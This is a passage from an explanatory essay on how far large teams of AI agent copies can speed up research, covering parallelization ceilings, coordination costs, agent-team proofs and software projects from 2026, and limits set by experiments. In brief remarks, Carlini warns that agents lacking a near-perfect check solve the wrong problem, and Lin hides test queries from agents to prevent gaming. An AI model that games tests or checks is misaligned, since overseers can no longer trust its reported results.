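Naam thinks that even a small constant exponent may be too generous for hard problems. With logarithmic returns, every tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount to the result. Naam finds that gains follow this pattern or flatten sooner in the clearest evidence on larger teams, and concludes that more agents help to solve many problems faster but do much less to solve harder ones. In one of Naam's examples, OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. Taken literally, those figures give an exponent of about 0.1. But they are a poor measure of λ, because a shortage of chips for experiments could produce the same result, and the extra tokens may have gone into better experiments.

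Another reason to distrust any exponent at very large N is that the historical record contains nothing like a sudden jump to a million researchers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that economists often assume λ is constant, but they do not make that assumption themselves. Chan and colleagues note that a hundredfold increase in the number of US researchers took seven decades. During that time universities, journals and research software also changed, and scientists found new ways to divide their work. A value of λ from that period includes the benefit of those changes, which a project that gained a million copies overnight would not have had time to make.

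### Trammell's ceiling on parallel research

If λ is constant and above zero, adding enough researchers can speed up progress without limit. With λ = 0.5, 2.8 billion copies would do one researcher's year of work in ten minutes. Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible and proposes a limit on how much research effort a field can use at once.

A company that doubles all its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods by doing the same thing twice, but two research teams that do the same thing produce only one new idea. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the problem into different tasks, have people or machines work on them at the same time and combine the results. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". One example is software that coordinates a team of AI agents so that a project can make good use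 of more computing power.

In Trammell's model, effective research effort is the smaller of two quantities: the raw effort available and the amount that current parallelization technology can absorb. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 copies and can usefully employ up to 10,000. If the number of copies grows tenfold each year while this ceiling doubles, after three years the laboratory has a million copies but can use only 80,000, and the other 920,000 add nothing. Trammell thinks that in the past the ceiling rose fast enough for a shortage of researchers to be the more important limit in most fields, so historical data would show little effect from the ceiling.

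Trammell applies the model to fully automated AI research. In the standard account, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an influential version of this account, concludes that this loop could overcome the growing difficulty of finding improvements. If the model includes a ceiling, the outcome also depends on how quickly the ceiling rises.

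| Growth of the ceiling | What follows once AI automates research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as effective research inputs | The standard result holds |
| Faster than the technological frontier, but slower than research inputs | Progress still explodes, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Growth may be faster than before, without accelerating indefinitely |

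Both accounts predict no explosion with fixed inputs if algorithms have improved more slowly than research inputs have grown. If algorithms have improved faster, the standard account predicts an explosion, but Trammell says we also need to know the returns to improving parallelization technology.

Even a laboratory with a great many chips could not try every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Trammell gives an extreme case in which each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model can only be 0 or 1. There would still be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, and storing them with today's technology would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and they choose better after seeing earlier results. Individual experiments can't be fully parallelized either, because some calculations in a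 training run must wait for earlier ones.

Trammell gives no estimate of the ceiling and says that hardly anyone has studied it. One way to estimate it would be to give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time. Trammell suggests improving the training efficiency of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. Because every group would have the same starting point and the same amount of time, experimenters could distinguish the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of a field over the years. They could also see at what size the agents mostly duplicate one another's work or lose time to coordination, and how much that size increases with better coordination software. In the paper behind the article, Trammell also proposes examining past NanoGPT improvements. If most of them work independently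 of one another, many researchers could have found them at the same time, but if they depend on one another, researchers probably had to find them in sequence.

Existing reports of AI improving NanoGPT can't replace Trammell's test. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, warns that these contributions are hard to compare with human effort and that people mostly report the successes. Engineers could run the test on their own problems, for instance by giving groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 copies one day to make the same bracket lighter.

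### Shared mistakes and easier coordination

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell observes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Today's copies are much less varied than a human team of the same size. Trammell expects developers will eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones, because they can alter a neural network far more easily than a brain.

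A standard statistical formula gives an idea of the cost. If N reviewers estimate the same quantity and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, their average is as reliable as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. As N grows, this number approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, even 100,000 copies are worth only ten independent reviewers. The formula applies to judgement and checking, so it doesn't prevent the copies from sharing out 10,000 separate calculations. It does mean that a project shouldn't rely on a vote among copies to find a flaw that they are all likely to miss. A different model, a human reviewer or a physical test would add more than the next thousand copies.

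Copies also have an advantage over people, because they can all start with the same knowledge and instructions. The benefit is clearest in the situation described by Brooks's law, which says that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, stated the law in *The Mythical Man-Month* in 1975. Newcomers need training, which takes time from the people who already know the project, and some tasks can't be split at all. Communication also becomes harder as a team grows. If everyone has to talk to everyone else, a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who must communicate. Ten people make 45 pairs, and 100,000 copies would make about 5 billion.

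Suppose each pair in a human team spends six minutes a week keeping in touch, and everyone works 40 hours. The team gets the most other work done, about 4,000 hours a week, when it has 200 people, each spending almost half the week on communication. A team of 300 does about 3,000 hours of other work, and a team of 400 does almost none. If AI copies needed only 36 seconds a week per pair, the best size would rise to about 2,000, but there would still be a limit. This is what Trammell means by a large one-time gain from replacing human researchers with machines.

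Managers avoid the problem by arranging people in small groups that report upwards, and copies could do the same. But a hierarchy adds to the serial depth. If 100,000 copies work in groups of ten, their results have to pass through five levels before one copy has the combined result. If combining the results takes four human hours at each level and the design goes through 50 rounds, the hierarchy adds 1,000 human hours to the chain, and the thinking time at s = 50 rises from 80 hours to 100.

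Copies may also stop being identical if they are trained for different tasks. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* argues that AI systems with the same weights (parameters) will collaborate better than people, because any additional training can be applied to all of them. A commenter replied that training a model for one task slightly worsens its performance on others, so nobody could simply merge a million separately trained specialists into one model with all their skills. If so, a project has to choose between copies that understand one another easily and copies that have learned different things.

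### The slow corporations

Brooks's law suggests that a much larger workforce may achieve disappointingly little. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* suggests the opposite, using a thought experiment that compares three imaginary AI companies with the same total computing power but very different amounts of labour.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
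| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Mixed, with some of the best | Among the world's 100 best |
| Computing power (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Researcher-years of labour | About 15 | 4,000 | 10 million |

The essay compares three imaginary companies. SlowCorp has a week to do its research, NormalCorp has a year, and AutomatedCorp has a year and AI researchers who work 50 times faster than people, so they do 50 years of work in that time. Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve much less in its week than NormalCorp in its year. The essay estimates that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp. It argues that if having so much less labour would slow progress that much, adding a similar amount should speed it up by a similar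 factor. AutomatedCorp should then make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and the essay's best guess is 20 times.

The author considers several reasons why the two steps might differ. Duplicated effort grows with the size of a team, so the first step multiplies the workforce by only five and the second by 50. A week is also very little time for people to get anything done, so the author is willing to give SlowCorp two. A more serious objection is that companies may already balance labour and computing power sensibly. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would lose most of the wheat, but a hundred times the usual water would hardly help. The author doubts that this matters much in AI research, because computing power there has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 with no sign that only a narrow range of proportions works. One commenter objected that the real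 limit might be the number of experiments near the largest scale, which hasn't grown in the same way.

Even the author's estimate implies steep diminishing returns. AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much labour as NormalCorp, and more capable workers, but progresses only 20 times as fast. Its researchers work 50 times as fast, which alone would make progress 50 times as fast if nothing else held them back.

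The symmetry fails in a project with a long physical stage. In the earlier 60-month example, making the designers 50 times slower would stretch the project to 1,236 months, more than 20 times its original length, while making them 50 times faster would shorten it only to about 36.5 months. A builder can tell how close a project is to such a limit from the schedule for tests and construction, whereas the essay's author can argue that nobody knows this for AI research.

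## What teams of AI agents have finished in days

In 2026 several AI companies set large teams of AI copies to work on single problems and published how long the work took. The companies call these copies agents because each one can run programs, edit files and send messages over many steps without waiting for a person. Most of the problems were in mathematics and software, where all the work is thinking and a computer can check much of the result. These cases are therefore the best evidence that thinking work can be done faster, but they are also the most favourable cases for it.

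### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians could not determine whether a fluid that starts out smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a fluid at rest can develop a singularity when a smooth outside force acts on it. A group of about 10,000 agents completed the proof 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them.

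People chose the problems and steered the agents a good deal. OpenAI's researchers gave separate groups of agents different versions of the question, some asking for a proof that flows stay smooth and others for a disproof. They also set easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. Nearly 100 agents settled the Euler question in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution and switched them to a newer version of the model. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.

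The agents could also draw on years of human work. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had proved by 2023 that a version of the Euler equations develops a singularity under an irregular outside force. They combined infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down. The remaining step was to do this with a smooth force, so the 88 hours cover only the final part of a longer research effort.

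The closest human comparison is the work of the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic on related problems. It took them almost a year, even with heavy use of AI, according to Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI's model benefited from drafts the pair had entered into Codex. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data helped improve its models.

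Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to formalise and verify the proof. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language, such as Lean, that lets a computer check every step. The project took about 105 hours from launch to checked proof.

The agents used approximately 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes. If 10,000 of them ran for all 88 hours, each averaged

130,000,000,000 / (10,000 × 88 × 3,600) ≈ 41 tokens per second

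The 10,000 agents probably did not all run the whole time, because OpenAI moved many of them to the problem after seeing the Euler solution. That solution took about 50 hours, which left at most 38 hours for the agents that joined afterward. If all 10,000 agents had used all the tokens in those 38 hours, each would have averaged 95 tokens per second.

Epoch AI assumes that a human-equivalent worker needs 100 tokens per second. At that rate, 130 billion tokens would equal about 361,000 hours of human thinking, or 180 working years. But an agent averaging 41 tokens per second for 88 hours would have done only 36 hours of human thinking, barely enough for a mathematician to read the background papers. Either the solution required a huge amount of parallel work and very little that had to be done in sequence, or this model thinks much faster than its token count suggests. The second seems more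 likely to be the main explanation.

The agents talked to one another surprisingly little. They sent 2.7 million messages, about 270 each, or one every 20 minutes. A team of 10,000 has about 50 million pairs, so if each message had one recipient, at least 94% of the pairs never communicated.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, or about $7 per agent per hour. The remaining 170 billion tokens went to other problems, and Navier–Stokes was the only Millennium problem that OpenAI announced solving in that effort.

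### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, so the agents that formalised it for Anthropic in August 2026 had the outline of a known proof to follow. They still had to write out every step that Wiles left to his readers, and a lot of background theory that nobody had put into Lean.

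Several dozen copies of Anthropic's model Claude did this in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens. The proof has 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems, so the agents used roughly 200,000 tokens per theorem. Mathematicians had begun the same task in 2024, in a project Kevin Buzzard started at Imperial College London, and expected it to take years.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day account, reports that people wrote no mathematics during the run, and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, occasionally told the agents which parts mattered most. However, the agents adapted 106 files from the Imperial College project and another human project. Lean and two independent programs checked the finished proof, and one of the two also confirmed that the agents had proved the right statement.

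Several earlier attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group at Columbia University designed with collaborators. It stores the project as a graph in which each statement links to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Agents could look up which pieces were ready to work on, and a plain-language description of every statement helped them find and reuse results. Each proof had its own file, so agents did not overwrite one another's work.

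The graph also reduced the number of steps that agents had to take one after another. One agent could show that a theorem follows from two smaller statements while other agents were still proving those statements. Work built on a false statement would be wasted, so other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones early.

The agents greatly overestimated how long their work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major part of the proof, but they finished it that evening.

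In November, 1,000 agents running a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours. Martin (2026) explains in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that this team didn't have Prove2Me and that no researcher directed it. One lead agent divided up the work, and the other 999 claimed tasks and shared notes through an ordinary database. But Anthropic started them off with 59 milestones on the way to the theorem and 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the first team had already proved.

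The second run was about nine times faster, only partly because the team was larger. The team produced about 70 million tokens an hour, compared with 23 million in the first run. If the first team had 50 agents, 20 times as many agents produced three times as many tokens per hour. The other factor of three came from needing only a third as many tokens, about two billion, because of some combination of the better model and the material from the first run.

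Even so, the second run shows that the longest chain in this version of the proof takes at most 28.7 hours at Fable 5.2's speed. The first run showed only that the chain took at most 11 days.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the second run's output would cost about $80,000. The agents also needed ordinary computers to run their tools. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. It solved this by giving each agent its own small virtual machine. An estimate of how many copies a project can use should therefore include these computers as well as the AI chips.

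### Longer proofs and safer software

Staff at the start-up Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents that formalised the proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). The formal proof has 43.1 million lines of Lean code. The classification lists the building blocks of every finite group, and groups are the mathematical description of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills some 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

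People did much more here than in the Fermat project. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors in its citation, and Axiom gave the agents an initial blueprint with 108 milestones. The system divided these into about 380 smaller tasks, according to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. There were dozens of agents, so most of them could stay busy as long as enough tasks were ready to start.

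The agents could not just copy the published proof, because parts of it were wrong. Most of the errors were minor, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the team had to prove another way. Nobody had formalised the classification by hand, so there is no human time to compare with the 24 days. In a 2024 discussion among Lean users, one participant thought it would be "hopeless" for people to try because the proof is so long, but expected that AI might manage it soon (Lean community, 2024).

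Axiom later used a looser arrangement to formalise the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra and geometry. In *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Mehta quotes an Axiom employee who says the agents found their own tasks and identified work they could do in parallel. So a planner need not specify every task in advance, at least when the source material is already in order.

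Formal proofs can also show that software is safe. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, it had to fix bugs first. People needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system, but this comparison favors Claude because some of its proofs cover much less. One, for example, rules out memory errors only in certain test programs and only for inputs up to a set size.

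### The C compiler of February 2026

Six months before the Fermat proof, a team of 16 agents, large for its time, wrote a compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run). The agents worked for two weeks without active human intervention and produced 100,000 lines of code and 140 million output tokens, at a cost of just under $20,000. Carlini, who describes the project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, estimates that this is a fraction of what it would have cost to write the compiler himself.

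The compiler could build a working version of the Linux operating system and passed 99% of most standard test suites. But it could not generate the compact code needed for one stage of starting Linux, so the agents used GCC, an established compiler, for that stage. Its programs ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all optimisations switched off. Towards the end, new features frequently broke old ones. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but did not fully succeed.

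At first the agents worked well in parallel, because each could choose a different failing test. Then they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which was one giant task. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC and only a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the problem was in the files the new compiler had compiled. This let each agent look for different bugs in different files.

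This worked only because a correct compiler already existed. An engineer could isolate faults in a new aircraft the same way, by testing one new part at a time in an old airframe, but somebody would have to build each part and fly the aircraft.

Among the projects for which both tokens and time were reported, there is no simple relation between team size and the speed of each agent. The figure of 50 agents for the first Fermat run is assumed, because Anthropic says only that there were dozens.

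| Project | Agents | Hours | Output tokens | Tokens per second per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | about 336 | 140 million | 7 |
| Fermat, first run | 50 (assumed) | about 264 | 6 billion | 126 |
| Fermat, second run | 1,000 | 28.7 | 2 billion | 19 |
| Navier–Stokes | about 10,000 | 88 | 130 billion | 41 |

An agent produces no tokens while it waits for a compiler, a test or another agent. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as up to 30% faster than its predecessor, so the drop from 126 to 19 tokens per second per agent probably means that the 1,000 agents spent much of their time waiting. Even if the first team had 99 agents, each would have averaged 64 tokens per second, still well above 19.

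### Controlled comparisons

None of these projects shows how much time a larger team saves, because each company either ran its project once with one team size or changed several things between runs. Experiments that use the same task throughout are smaller, and most compare ways of organising a team rather than numbers of agents.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) provides the most direct comparison of divisible and sequential tasks, though it predates the large teams. It tested single agents against several kinds of small team. On financial analysis, which agents can split into separate questions, a team with a coordinator did about 80% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step changes what is possible next, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse.

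Searching for bugs is close to ideal for dividing among agents, since they can read different files at the same time. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compared agents that coordinated with agents that searched independently. According to *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, a Chinese account of the experiments by 冷眸 (2026), a team of 45 agents sharing a forum found 266 bugs in 15 software projects using about 27 million output tokens, while independent agents found 21 using about 6.5 million.

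When searching the same directories, the coordinated team and the independent agents used about the same number of tokens per bug. Overall, the team used about 100,000 tokens per bug and the independent agents about 310,000, but about half of the team's bugs came from parts of the code that the independent agents had not been asked to search. The two methods found mostly different bugs, with only 12 in common, so the team missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found. Using both methods would therefore find more bugs than using either alone.

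The same account reports that when tasks depended on one another, adding agents did not automatically make a group more efficient. Some groups avoided conflict by dividing the work so completely that they hardly collaborated. When researchers split the relevant facts among agents, groups chose the best option at most about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent that had all the facts.

How a team is organised can matter more than how good its model is. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin) describes a test in which the software company Cursor had teams of agents recreate the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. Cursor compared an old and a new way of organising the agents, with the same models and time limit. In the new system, planning agents divided the work and recorded design decisions in shared documents, other agents did the work, and neutral agents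 resolved conflicting edits. After four hours, teams using the new system passed 73% to 85% of a large set of test queries, while those using the old one passed 11% to 77%.

With one model, Grok 4.5, the old team submitted 68,000 changes in two hours, about 70 times the new team's rate. It had more than 70,000 editing conflicts and wrote three versions of one component before Cursor paused it. The new team had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and passed 80% of the tests. Counting tokens or changes would have made the worse team look far more productive.

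Cursor also found that only a small part of the work needed the best model. All combinations of models under the new system eventually passed every test, but the cost ranged from $1,339 for a strong planner with cheap workers to $10,565 for a strong model in every role.

In Cursor's experiment, every agent worked for the same owner. Engineering projects involve clients, contractors and suppliers, each of whom may have their own agents. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of users who shared something, such as a budget or a food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some teams stalled as they grew. When agents shared a budget, it helped to state priorities clearly and to appoint a leader, similar to the main contractor on a building site.

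These results may soon be out of date, because developers have begun to train models for teamwork. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools to exchange messages. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said in 2025 that nothing researchers had tried in this area worked very well. If such training continues to help, it will raise the number of agents a project can usefully employ, which Trammell treats as a ceiling. Nobody has yet published results from the test Trammell proposed for measuring that number.

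### Why cheap checking matters

A team of thousands of language models makes many mistakes, but these do little harm in formal mathematics. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again. The checker is also a small program, so people can examine it much more thoroughly than they could examine millions of lines of proof.

Checking proofs in Lean also makes the work easier to divide. Once Lean has accepted a lemma, 999 other agents can use it without reading the proof or trusting the agent that wrote it. In most human teams, someone has to review a colleague's work before others can safely rely on it. Checking also reduces the risk from copies that share the same blind spots, because Lean will reject a false argument even if a hundred copies judge it correct.

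Computers can check some proofs much faster than people can. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the organisation that develops Lean had run the code through its checker by the next day and had "full confidence" in the proof. Reviewers took months to check Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and a question one of them asked two months in exposed a gap that took about a year to repair.

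Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches the question people meant to ask. People still have to compare the two, which is feasible for one theorem but harder for a large piece of software. Tests are weaker than proofs because a program can pass every test and still have errors the tests don't cover. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment, and warns that without a nearly perfect check, Claude will solve the wrong problem. Lin avoided one form of this failure by never telling the agents that the test queries existed.

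When people have to check the work of AI agents, a backlog soon forms. An earlier Claude model, Mythos Preview, found 23,019 possible security flaws in 281 open-source projects. By May 2026 outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them, leaving 21,119 unchecked, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*. About 91% of the reviewed flaws were real. Even confirmed flaws may go unrepaired for months. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers and knew of repairs for only 629, or 12%.

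Mythos Preview's searches produced thousands of results in a short time, so they could be called a success by the same standard as the Fermat proof. But the project was still mostly unfinished when measured by how much software had been repaired. A planner should therefore count the time until someone can use the result, which for a design means until the builder is willing to build it.

### From proofs to engineering designs

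An engineering design is a less convenient problem than a theorem because its requirements can change. The Fermat project had a one-line goal that stayed fixed, but a client may ask for a quieter aircraft halfway through the design, or discover that the cheapest version is too heavy. Two methods from the mathematical projects still apply. Engineers can specify the loads and dimensions where two parts meet, then design both parts at once, as agents did when they used lemmas that others had yet to prove. They can also automate many checks, such as whether pipes collide or a beam meets the building code.

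The published examples closest to engineering are less finished than the proofs. BusinessToday's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that more than 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents built a working prototype of an operating system in eight days. The model also designed three working electronic devices, including a speakerphone, with manufacturing support from the company Diode. These devices show that AI designs can be manufactured successfully, but they are small, and a faulty speakerphone does much less harm than a faulty bridge.

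Successful projects are also more likely to be published. Anthropic mentioned its failed attempts at Fermat after it had succeeded, and a company whose agents spent a month on a turbine without result would have little reason to announce it. The cases show that AI agents can do very large amounts of thinking in days, but not how often a new project would go as well.

Suppose a design needs a million hours of human work, and automatic checks cover 90% of it. The agents might finish everything in a week. If engineers must review the remaining 100,000 hours of work, and need one hour to check every 20 hours of work, the review takes 5,000 hours, or five weeks for 25 reviewers working 40 hours a week. If automatic checks covered 98% of the work, the review would take one week, which would save far more time than doubling the number of agents.

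## Experiments and tests that thinking must wait for

A computer can check a proof because mathematicians have already written down every rule the proof must obey. To check a bridge's foundations, engineers also need to know how strong the soil is. If nobody has drilled at the site, the existing records are consistent with both strong and weak soil, and a million AI copies studying those records cannot find out which is there.

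To judge whether analysis alone could settle a doubtful fact, a planner can write down two answers that would lead to different designs and ask whether a good enough analysis of existing data would rule one out. If it wouldn't, somebody has to measure something, as the designers of the first atomic bombs found in 1944 while they waited for plutonium samples from a reactor.

### Amodei's limiting factors

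In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of AI copies that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, work 10 to 100 times as fast as people and can direct laboratories by computer. He lists five limits they would still face, and expects most of them to loosen with time.

| Limiting factor | Example | What might loosen it |
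|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Laboratory methods that replace animal experiments |
| Need for data | Physicists have many theories of particles and too few measurements to choose between them | Building a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Better measuring tools, in some fields |
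| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements on clinical trials | Better-run trials, or science that needs fewer of them |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Amodei forecasts that such AI would achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He reasons that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy trial and error. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Amodei guesses that abundant talent could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent.

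The CRISPR example shows a delay that better thinking might have removed. It's weaker evidence for the tenfold figure, because a list of famous successes leaves out the ideas that looked equally good but failed in the laboratory, and somebody would have had to test those too.

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both mean going at least 100 times faster, so the difference must come from the time taken by experiments that must be done in sequence. If a discovery needs four successive rounds of animal experiments and each round takes six months, it takes two years. A thousand laboratories could make a thousand such discoveries in those two years, but none could finish in one year. An engineering project is usually waiting for a particular discovery, and adding AI copies or laboratories doesn't shorten that wait.

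### Ways to need fewer or faster tests

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn in a 2025 book that superhuman AI would cause human extinction, think people overestimate how much the need for experiments would limit AI. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the book's website, they accept that minds thinking a thousand times faster might not produce technology a thousand times faster. But they argue that such minds would notice they were waiting for tests and would work on reducing the delay. Each method they suggest for this works only under certain conditions.

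| Method | Example | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse old data | Einstein's theory of gravity explained known irregularities in Mercury's orbit | Nobody has recorded the relevant fact |
| Simulate | AI systems have learned to pilot robots, sometimes entirely in simulation | The simulator leaves out something important |
| Run many quick tests in parallel | Cheap, unreliable tests replace one slow, reliable test | All the tests share the same error |
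| Combine tests | One complicated experiment answers several questions | The effects are too tangled to separate |
| Build faster apparatus | One engineered bacterium makes every drug a team wants to try | The apparatus takes longer to develop than the tests it replaces |
| Build for every outcome | GPS satellites carried one clock corrected for relativity and one without the correction | There are too many possible outcomes |

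If a quick test is right 70% of the time and errors are independent, the majority result of 25 tests run in parallel will be right about 98% of the time. But if the tests all use liver cells in a dish and the drug damages the heart, none of the 25 will detect the damage.

Combining tests can save a lot of work too. A team can estimate the effects of seven separate changes to a machine from eight runs, each with a different mixture of the changes. To get the same precision by making one change at a time, the team could run the unchanged machine and each of the seven altered versions four times, for a total of 32 runs. The shorter method assumes that no change alters the effect of another. If two changes interact, the team may need another round of tests to identify them.

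Designing for every possible outcome works when a project has one or two unknowns. For example, a bracket with adjustable holes could fit either of two engines. But ten yes-or-no unknowns have 1,024 combinations, and a machine that worked in all of them would probably be too heavy or too expensive to use.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the first method with the history of general relativity. Einstein completed the theory in 1915, and astronomers first tested it on new data during the solar eclipse of 1919, but careful thinkers could already tell from Mercury's orbit that it was right. The example is fair, but the data took a long time to collect. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier identified the irregularity in Mercury's orbit in 1859, using observations that went back to the 1690s. A faster Einstein could have reached the theory sooner only because others had already spent more than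 a century observing Mercury.

They also compare software with space probes. Programmers release software that doesn't quite work and then fix it, because testing is cheap. Engineers who build a probe spend much longer getting it right before launch, and fit it with general-purpose instruments so that they can try new ideas afterwards. People already substitute thinking for tests when tests are expensive. AI copies could replace many more tests this way, but a project that has already replaced many, such as a space probe, may have fewer left that are easy to replace.

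### The Human Genome Project

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as an example of people repeatedly finding and removing bottlenecks. Its planners expected reading human DNA to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. The project finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using improved methods and equipment.

Researchers could not have deduced the genome's sequence by thought alone, so they had to read it. But if they mapped just over half of the genome in the last two of 13 years, they worked at least 5.5 times as fast in those two years as they had on average in the first 11. Thinking had helped to make the measurement much faster.

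The whole project still finished only 13% sooner than planned, because the better equipment arrived near the end. Faster designers might have produced it earlier, but they would still have had to build and test each generation of machines. The work was also unusually easy to divide among laboratories, because each could read its stretch of DNA without waiting for another's results. An engine project would gain less from extra machines if the engine had to pass one test before engineers could design the next.

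### Tests whose length is part of the result

Some tests take a long time because they measure what happens over a long period. A doctor who wants to know how many patients are alive five years after treatment has to wait five years or rely on some earlier sign. But much of the delay in drug trials occurs because many drugs barely work, so researchers need large studies to distinguish a small benefit from chance. Amodei is right to separate these two causes of delay.

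A standard formula gives the number of deaths a trial must record to compare two groups of equal size:

D = 31.4 / (ln h)²

Here h is the death rate with the drug divided by the rate without it. The formula gives the number of deaths the trial must record to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Testing a drug that cuts the death rate by 20% (h = 0.8) requires about 630 deaths, and testing one that cuts it by 70% (h = 0.3) requires 22. If the trial records ten deaths a month, the weaker drug takes more than five years to test and the stronger one about two months.

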